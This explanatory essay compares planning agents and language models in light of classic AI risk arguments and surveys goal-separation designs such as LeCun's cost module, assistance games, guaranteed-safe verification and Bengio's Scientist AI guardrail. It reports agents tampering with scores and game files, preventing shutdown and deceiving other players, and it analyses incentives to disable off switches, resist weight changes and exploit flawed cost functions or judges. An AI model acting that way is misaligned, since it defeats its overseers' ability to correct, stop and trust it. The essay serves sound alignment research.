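The classic arguments might apply more directly to one system than to another because its structure is closer to the one they describe, or because it more often behaves as they predict. In general, planners are closer in structure, but language models more often behave as predicted.

| System | Match in structure | Predicted behaviour so far | Where researchers observed it |
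|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero and MuZero | Close: explicit planner and score | Useful means within a game, such as protecting a queen | Board games and Atari games |
| Cicero and AlphaProof | Close: explicit planner guided by trained networks | Deception of other players by Cicero | Diplomacy and formal proofs |
| Language-model agent | Partial: goal in the prompt, written plans | Tampering with scores, preventing shutdown, an unauthorised attack | Computers with files, code and sometimes a network |
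| Reasoning model without tools | Partial: written plans for one answer | Instrumental plans in imagined situations | Text |
| Next-word predictor | Distant: no planner or score when it runs | Text about such behaviour | Text |

The second ranking is weak evidence about architecture, because the systems had such different opportunities. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess without interfering with its off switch, but it could only choose chess moves. A harmless planner and one that would disable the switch given the chance would therefore have the same record. AlphaProof also had extensive reinforcement learning and an explicit search, but it could only submit proof steps to Lean.

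The chess experiments come closest to a comparison on the same task. AlphaZero is far better at planning a win, but the language-model agents had access to the computer and knew what a computer was. Only the agents have tampered with the game, so in this case the difference in behaviour seems to come from the premises about the world model and the available actions rather than from the planner.

That doesn't show that explicit planning is harmless when the other premises hold. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare an agent that searches over plans with one that doesn't, in the same world and with the same available actions. An agent that used a language model to predict the consequences of real actions, and compared many plans before each one, would rank high on structure and have the opportunities that AlphaZero lacks. Cicero already combines a planner with a model of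 what people will say and do, though only for the length of a board game.

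## Whether a separate goal component makes an agent safer

In the classic arguments, a goal joined to a planner is a source of danger. But some AI researchers think an agent with a separate goal component could be safer than a language model, because people would know where its goal was and could change it.

### The case for a separate goal

Engineers can read an agent's goal when it is a separate component. The reward function of a PETS agent, for example, is ordinary code. Engineers can also trace a particular choice to the future the world model predicted for it, which the reward function scored highest. To explain an action by a policy network, they would have to infer its purpose from the network's activations.

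Developers can also correct the goal. An edit to the reward function affects the next plan, whereas removing an unwanted tendency from a language model takes further training, which may miss some of the situations in which the tendency appears. To constrain the agent, developers can add a penalty for certain outcomes, and the planner will apply it to every plan it considers, including plans for situations that never came up in training.

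Having a separate goal component does not make the goal good, and anyone with access to the component could install a harmful goal just as quickly as a good one. The advantage also depends on the three conditions for a split between goal and optimiser: a component encodes the goal, the agent uses that component to choose actions, and somebody can replace it without retraining the rest of the agent.

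### LeCun's architecture

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, set out a well-known design of this kind in his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, a world model predicts future states, and an *actor* looks for the best sequence of actions. A *cost module* rates each state with a single number, which LeCun likens to discomfort. A configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

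The cost module has two parts, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes. The *intrinsic cost* is fixed, and measures immediate trouble such as damage to the agent or a breach of a built-in rule. The *critic* is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so it is a value function with the sign reversed. A simple version of the actor's problem is

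$$\hat{a}_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{IC}(s_t) + \mathrm{TC}(s_T) \right], \qquad s_t = M(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

where $\mathrm{IC}$ is the intrinsic cost, $\mathrm{TC}$ is the trained critic and $M$ is the world model.

Suppose a robot has to carry coffee across an office. The direct route has a cost of 2 for time and energy, but the world model predicts that the robot will hit somebody, which adds 50 to the cost. A detour has a cost of 5 and hits nobody, so the robot takes the detour. Its developers do not need to train it on collisions involving coffee, as long as the world model predicts the collision and the cost module penalises it.

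LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour could not drift. He suggested it might include equivalents of pain and hunger, such as excessive force on a joint or a low battery. The cost might fall when the agent meets something new, when people praise it, or when people nearby are happy.

This design meets the first two conditions whenever the actor plans. It meets the third less well, because the critic learned to predict the old cost and would keep predicting it for a while after engineers installed a new one. The agent can also act without planning. In slides for a physics institute, LeCun (2022) describes a mode in which a policy module reacts directly to the perceived state. The cost module may still rate that state, but the agent doesn't compare the costs of different actions before acting. In this mode, a built-in rule can affect the agent's choice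 only through earlier training, much as in DreamerV3.

### What LeCun has claimed and built

On slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that AI systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk, part of which appears in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he made the same point and named language models as the systems that depend on fine-tuning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises another discussion, in which he compared making AI safe to making aircraft safe, which depends on careful engineering and regulation.

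LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to the note about him in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. The company launched in January 2026. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* lists factory robots, self-driving cars and surgical robots among the intended uses of AMI's world models. The company has raised $1 billion. In a press release quoted in *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI That Understands the Physical World*, it promises systems that can reason and plan and are "controllable and safe".

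The research systems closest to this proposal implement only part of it. V-JEPA 2-AC, from LeCun's time at Meta, and the later LeWorldModel both plan towards a goal image. They have no fixed penalty for harming people and no critic, so their results are evidence about how well the proposed design plans, but not about whether it is safe.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes (2023) accepts in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable AI. He objects that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost, and that LeCun's few sentences on the subject point in the wrong direction.

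He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. A capable agent that minimises hunger has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. One that avoids pain has a reason to stop people from causing it, and a curious one has a reason to secure interesting things to do without asking permission. These are cases of instrumental convergence. Leaving out these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. Treating the agent well wouldn't solve it either, because people respond to kindness partly out of other motives, such as friendship, which designers would have to build into the agent.

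LeCun proposed social drives. To see how they might work, Byrnes imagines workers labelling frames from a robot's camera for whether the robot is with people, whether those people are happy, and whether anyone is praising it or in pain. Developers then train a network to predict a combined score and freeze that network inside the cost module. A robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin drips might score very well, since its victims could be pain-free and grateful. Byrnes argues that the design gives no strong reason to expect the robot to avoid doing this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would do it.

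The frozen network would have to score scenes unlike any it had met in training, and the critic, also trained, would have to predict the cost of unfamiliar plans. The planner searches for low costs, so it also favours plans whose costs look low because of errors in either component. In one of Byrnes's examples, a robot finds that films of happy people satisfy its social drive. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures produce extraordinarily good scores. The robot then has a reason to stop anyone who might switch the film off.

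A commenter objected that LeCun's cost module would read the world model's internal state rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the frozen network generalise but would make labelling harder. If somebody feels physically well but is deeply distressed, the right label might depend on which of these facts the robot's internal state represents at that moment. Millidge's worry about shifting representations applies here too, because the world model would keep learning while the cost module stayed frozen. Another commenter suggested changing the world model only slowly, perhaps between released versions, so that the cost module and its human supervisors could keep up. That would also slow the agent's learning.

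In July 2026 Byrnes extended the argument to all AGI projects based on reinforcement learning or search, and named AMI Labs as one of them. He thinks the cost functions people usually suggest to him fall into three groups. Some would have terrible results if an agent pursued them ruthlessly, others are too vague to assess, and the rest are trained networks whose errors a strong planner would exploit. A reader proposed using a language model as the judge, provided that fooling it took more ability than the agent had. Byrnes doubted that developers could count on this. The attackers that beat KataGo used less than 14% of the computing power that went into training it, and an AGI might invent concepts that were new to the judge.

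In these failures, the world model predicts well and the planner finds a plan with a low cost, but the result is dangerous because the cost was wrong. LeCun's argument still holds in some cases. On a factory arm, engineers can write a limit on force in terms of what a sensor measures, and a planner that respects the limit is safer. This is harder with costs such as human distress, which no sensor measures, and with agents capable enough to look for ways round the costs. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind, but he wants researchers to find it before they make such agents more capable.

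### Keeping the parts separate

A separate goal component is easier to inspect only if the components keep doing what their names suggest. In his proposal, LeCun assumes that the world model and the actor stay distinct throughout training, but he does not defend the assumption. If they do, engineers can find out why the agent acted by looking at which future it predicted and how the cost module scored that future. If the goal spreads into other parts, the cost module shows only part of what the agent is pursuing.

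A commenter on Byrnes's essay expected this kind of leakage. Training fits the actor to the critic and the critic to the actor's behaviour, so each may come to do some planning and evaluation of its own. The actor might also settle on something other than what the critic favours. Byrnes agreed that such failures were possible but thought the more exotic ones, such as a complete planner hidden in the world model, were unlikely in this kind of system and fairly easy to prevent. He also sees a practical benefit in the architecture, because even if researchers can't interpret the contents of the world model or the value function, they know which is which, where each is stored and how training updates it.

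Existing agents give some support to both views. Training for one goal shaped MuZero's world model, whereas Dreamer 4's developers deliberately kept the task out of theirs. It seems that designers have to enforce separation during training and can't get it just by dividing the agent into separate components.

### Assistance games

If designers can't specify the right goal, they can let the agent learn it from the person it is helping. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, under different names.

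Uncertainty about what a person wants gives the assistant a reason to watch before it acts. Suppose a person is about to build a wall of ten blocks, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that it should be stone and a 40% chance that it should be wood. The assistant scores 1 for each correct block it places and loses 1 for each wrong one. If it builds the whole wall in stone, its expected score is 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2. If it waits for the person to place the first block, it can get the other nine right and score 9.

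The same reasoning affects the incentive to resist shutdown, which *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses. Suppose a robot's plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the operator and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the robot disables its off switch and carries out the plan, the average result is worth 4. If it leaves the switch alone, and the operator can recognise a harmful plan and stop it, the average rises to 8. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, because the plan is worth 10 either way. If the operator also stops good plans by mistake 5% of the time, that robot does slightly better by disabling the switch.

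Assistance games remained limited to very small problems for years, partly because planning under uncertainty about the goal takes so much computation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extended AlphaZero to a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Only the person can see the blueprint. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals.

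Like AlphaZero's network, AssistanceZero's has outputs for the policy and the value. It also has an output that predicts the person's next action and another that predicts the goal, as a probability for each type of block at each location. Tree search uses these predictions to estimate the reward of an imagined step:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^{H}, a^{R};\, \theta)\; \hat{p}(\theta \mid h)$$

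Here $\theta$ is a possible goal, $h$ is the history so far, and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the person and the assistant. If the network gives a 70% chance that a location should hold stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistants with simulated people because real people could not have played enough games. They first compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard model-free method, using a simulated person trained to imitate recorded human players.

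| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

They think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Most early attempts to place a block were wrong, so PPO learned to build almost nothing.

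A second comparison tested AssistanceZero against two assistants whose training resembled the first stages of training a language model. One was trained to predict what a person would do next, and the other was a version of it that had also learned from a human expert's example. Each saved the simulated person only 4 or 5 actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero saved about 65.

Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that had learned from the expert and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of building actions people needed, and it learned from their corrections. When it had made a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the others.

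Assistance games rely on the first two conditions. The assistant must represent its beliefs about the goal and consult them when it acts. Assistance games rely only partly on the third condition, because new evidence changes those beliefs while the assistant is running, without an engineer changing them.

The last row of the table shows that an assistant can stop meeting the second condition without performing any worse. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search, the policy output chose every action without using the assistant's explicit prediction of the goal, and the assistant helped just as much. The policy had evidently learned during training to infer what the person wanted. Editing the explicit prediction in this version would change nothing, and nobody could be sure that the policy would stay as responsive to correction outside Minecraft.

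The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave, because it infers the goal from what they do. In tests with eight kinds of simulated people, the assistants trained with near-perfect builders did worst. Real people build more slowly and make mistakes, and an assistant that expects perfection will misread them. It might then become certain of the wrong goal and lose its reason to defer.

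The shared reward also matters. Rewarding one variant of PPO only for its own actions raised its share of the building from 2.2% to 3.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

### Redirecting a search that training produced

Some networks, such as the Sokoban agents, learn to plan without being given a planner. In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to use this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*. He assumes that a capable network will contain a general search procedure that takes its target as an input. He also assumes that the network will have internal concepts that match human ones, perhaps including what its user intends. Researchers would locate the search procedure and the right concept,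 then make that concept the search's target.

Unlike LeCun's proposal, this one does not require anyone to write a definition of the target by hand, because the network has already learned one. Researchers could also wait to choose the target until they had seen which concepts the network contained.

Replacing an agent's goal to make it safer depends almost entirely on the third condition, that the search pursues the new goal as well as it pursued the old one. The Sokoban experiments give this approach limited support, because Bush and colleagues could change the agent's individual plans but did not find a component for "boxes on targets" that they could replace with another goal. If the search relies on heuristics that suit only the old goal, a redirected network may pursue a mixture of the two goals or achieve neither, like the agents whose components reflected different rewards. Even if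 the goal were replaced cleanly, the planner would still search for whatever best satisfied a learned concept, including the concept's errors.

### Checking plans against a written specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts the separate component outside the agent. Its framework has a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*. The verifier has to produce a proof that people can check, showing that the system's outputs meet the specification according to the world model. The proof can be about probabilities, for example that the chance of a certain accident is below one in a million.

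The system that proposes the plans can then be a network nobody understands, because the guarantee doesn't depend on its goals. The two separate parts are this system and the specification. The first condition applies in a weaker form, because engineers only have to specify what must not happen, which is often easier than specifying what should. They might write a rule that a warehouse robot must never enter a marked area while a person is there. It would be much harder to specify that an AI system must not manipulate its users. The check would not catch any harm they failed to describe.

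The second condition is essential because the proof doesn't cover any effects the system has through outputs that the verifier doesn't examine. The third is easier to meet because engineers can edit the specification and rerun the verifier, though some plans that passed before may then fail.

A proof also holds only if the world model is right. Suppose the verifier shows that an accident has at most a one-in-a-million chance, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The possible error in the model then matters far more than the one-in-a-million bound. A strong planner searching for plans that the verifier will accept may find plans for which the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues propose making the model conservative, so that it covers a range of possibilities where the facts are uncertain. With a very conservative model, however, the verifier would reject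 many useful plans.

### A predictor without a goal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" without a goal, which explains and predicts but does not try to bring anything about. It has a world model that generates theories to account for the data, and a second part that answers questions by averaging over those theories in proportion to their probability.

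One proposal is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and gives the action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 10% and gives it a 50% chance. The average, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 5.1%. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, although it would have allowed it if the estimate had used only the more probable theory.

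This design reverses the first condition, because it is safe only as long as no component encodes something to achieve. It could acquire a goal in two ways. Training might produce a planner inside the predictor, a possibility Cohen and Hutter considered for programs that imitate people. Or somebody could add a goal on purpose. A program that accurately predicts what would happen if we took a given action is a world model, and a short loop that runs many plans through it and carries out the best would turn it into a planning agent. Separating the predictor more fully from any goal may therefore make it easier for somebody to supply one, so its developers would have to control who could use it and how.

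### Motives that supervisors can adjust

Byrnes has suggested a design of his own for agents that do have goals. In place of a single trained value function, he would use perhaps dozens of *assessment functions*, each trained to predict one result of the plan, and a simple formula that combines them:

$$D(\text{plan}) = \sum_i w_i\, A_i(\text{plan})$$

$A_i$ is an assessment, $w_i$ is its current weight and $D$ is how desirable the plan is to the agent. A weighted sum is only the simplest possibility. All the complicated, trained parts are in the assessments, so people can read the formula that turns them into a motive.

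Byrnes thinks human brains work somewhat like this. One assessment might predict whether a plan will lead to a large meal. Older parts of the brain give that prediction a positive weight when the person is hungry and a negative weight when the person is full. An agent could learn the same behaviour from rewards alone, but it would need more trial and error.

Suppose a delivery robot rates each plan from 0 to 1 for progress with its task and for disturbance to people. A fast route scores 0.9 and 0.6, and a quiet one scores 0.6 and 0.1. With weights of 1 for progress and −0.2 for disturbance, the fast route totals 0.78 and the quiet one 0.58. If a supervisor changes the disturbance weight to −1, the totals become 0.3 and 0.5, and the robot switches to the quiet route on its next trip. Byrnes compares this with steering a car, where the wheels have to respond at once. LeCun's configurator, which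 can adjust the intrinsic cost for different tasks, might serve a similar purpose.

The design relies on all three conditions, and most heavily on the third. Supervisors have to be able to change the weights, without replacing the trained assessments, and get a competent agent with different priorities. If the policy or the planner's habits had adapted to the old weights, the robot might keep proposing only fast routes, leaving no better option to choose under the new weights. The assessments could also contain errors, which the planner would then exploit. Byrnes says he has no detailed plan for which assessments to train.

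A capable agent could also have a reason to stop supervisors from changing its weights, just as it might have a reason to stop them from switching it off. Byrnes suggests making the agent value being open to adjustment. He suspects this would require tools for finding the concept of adjustment inside the world model, so that supervisors could directly set how desirable the agent finds it.
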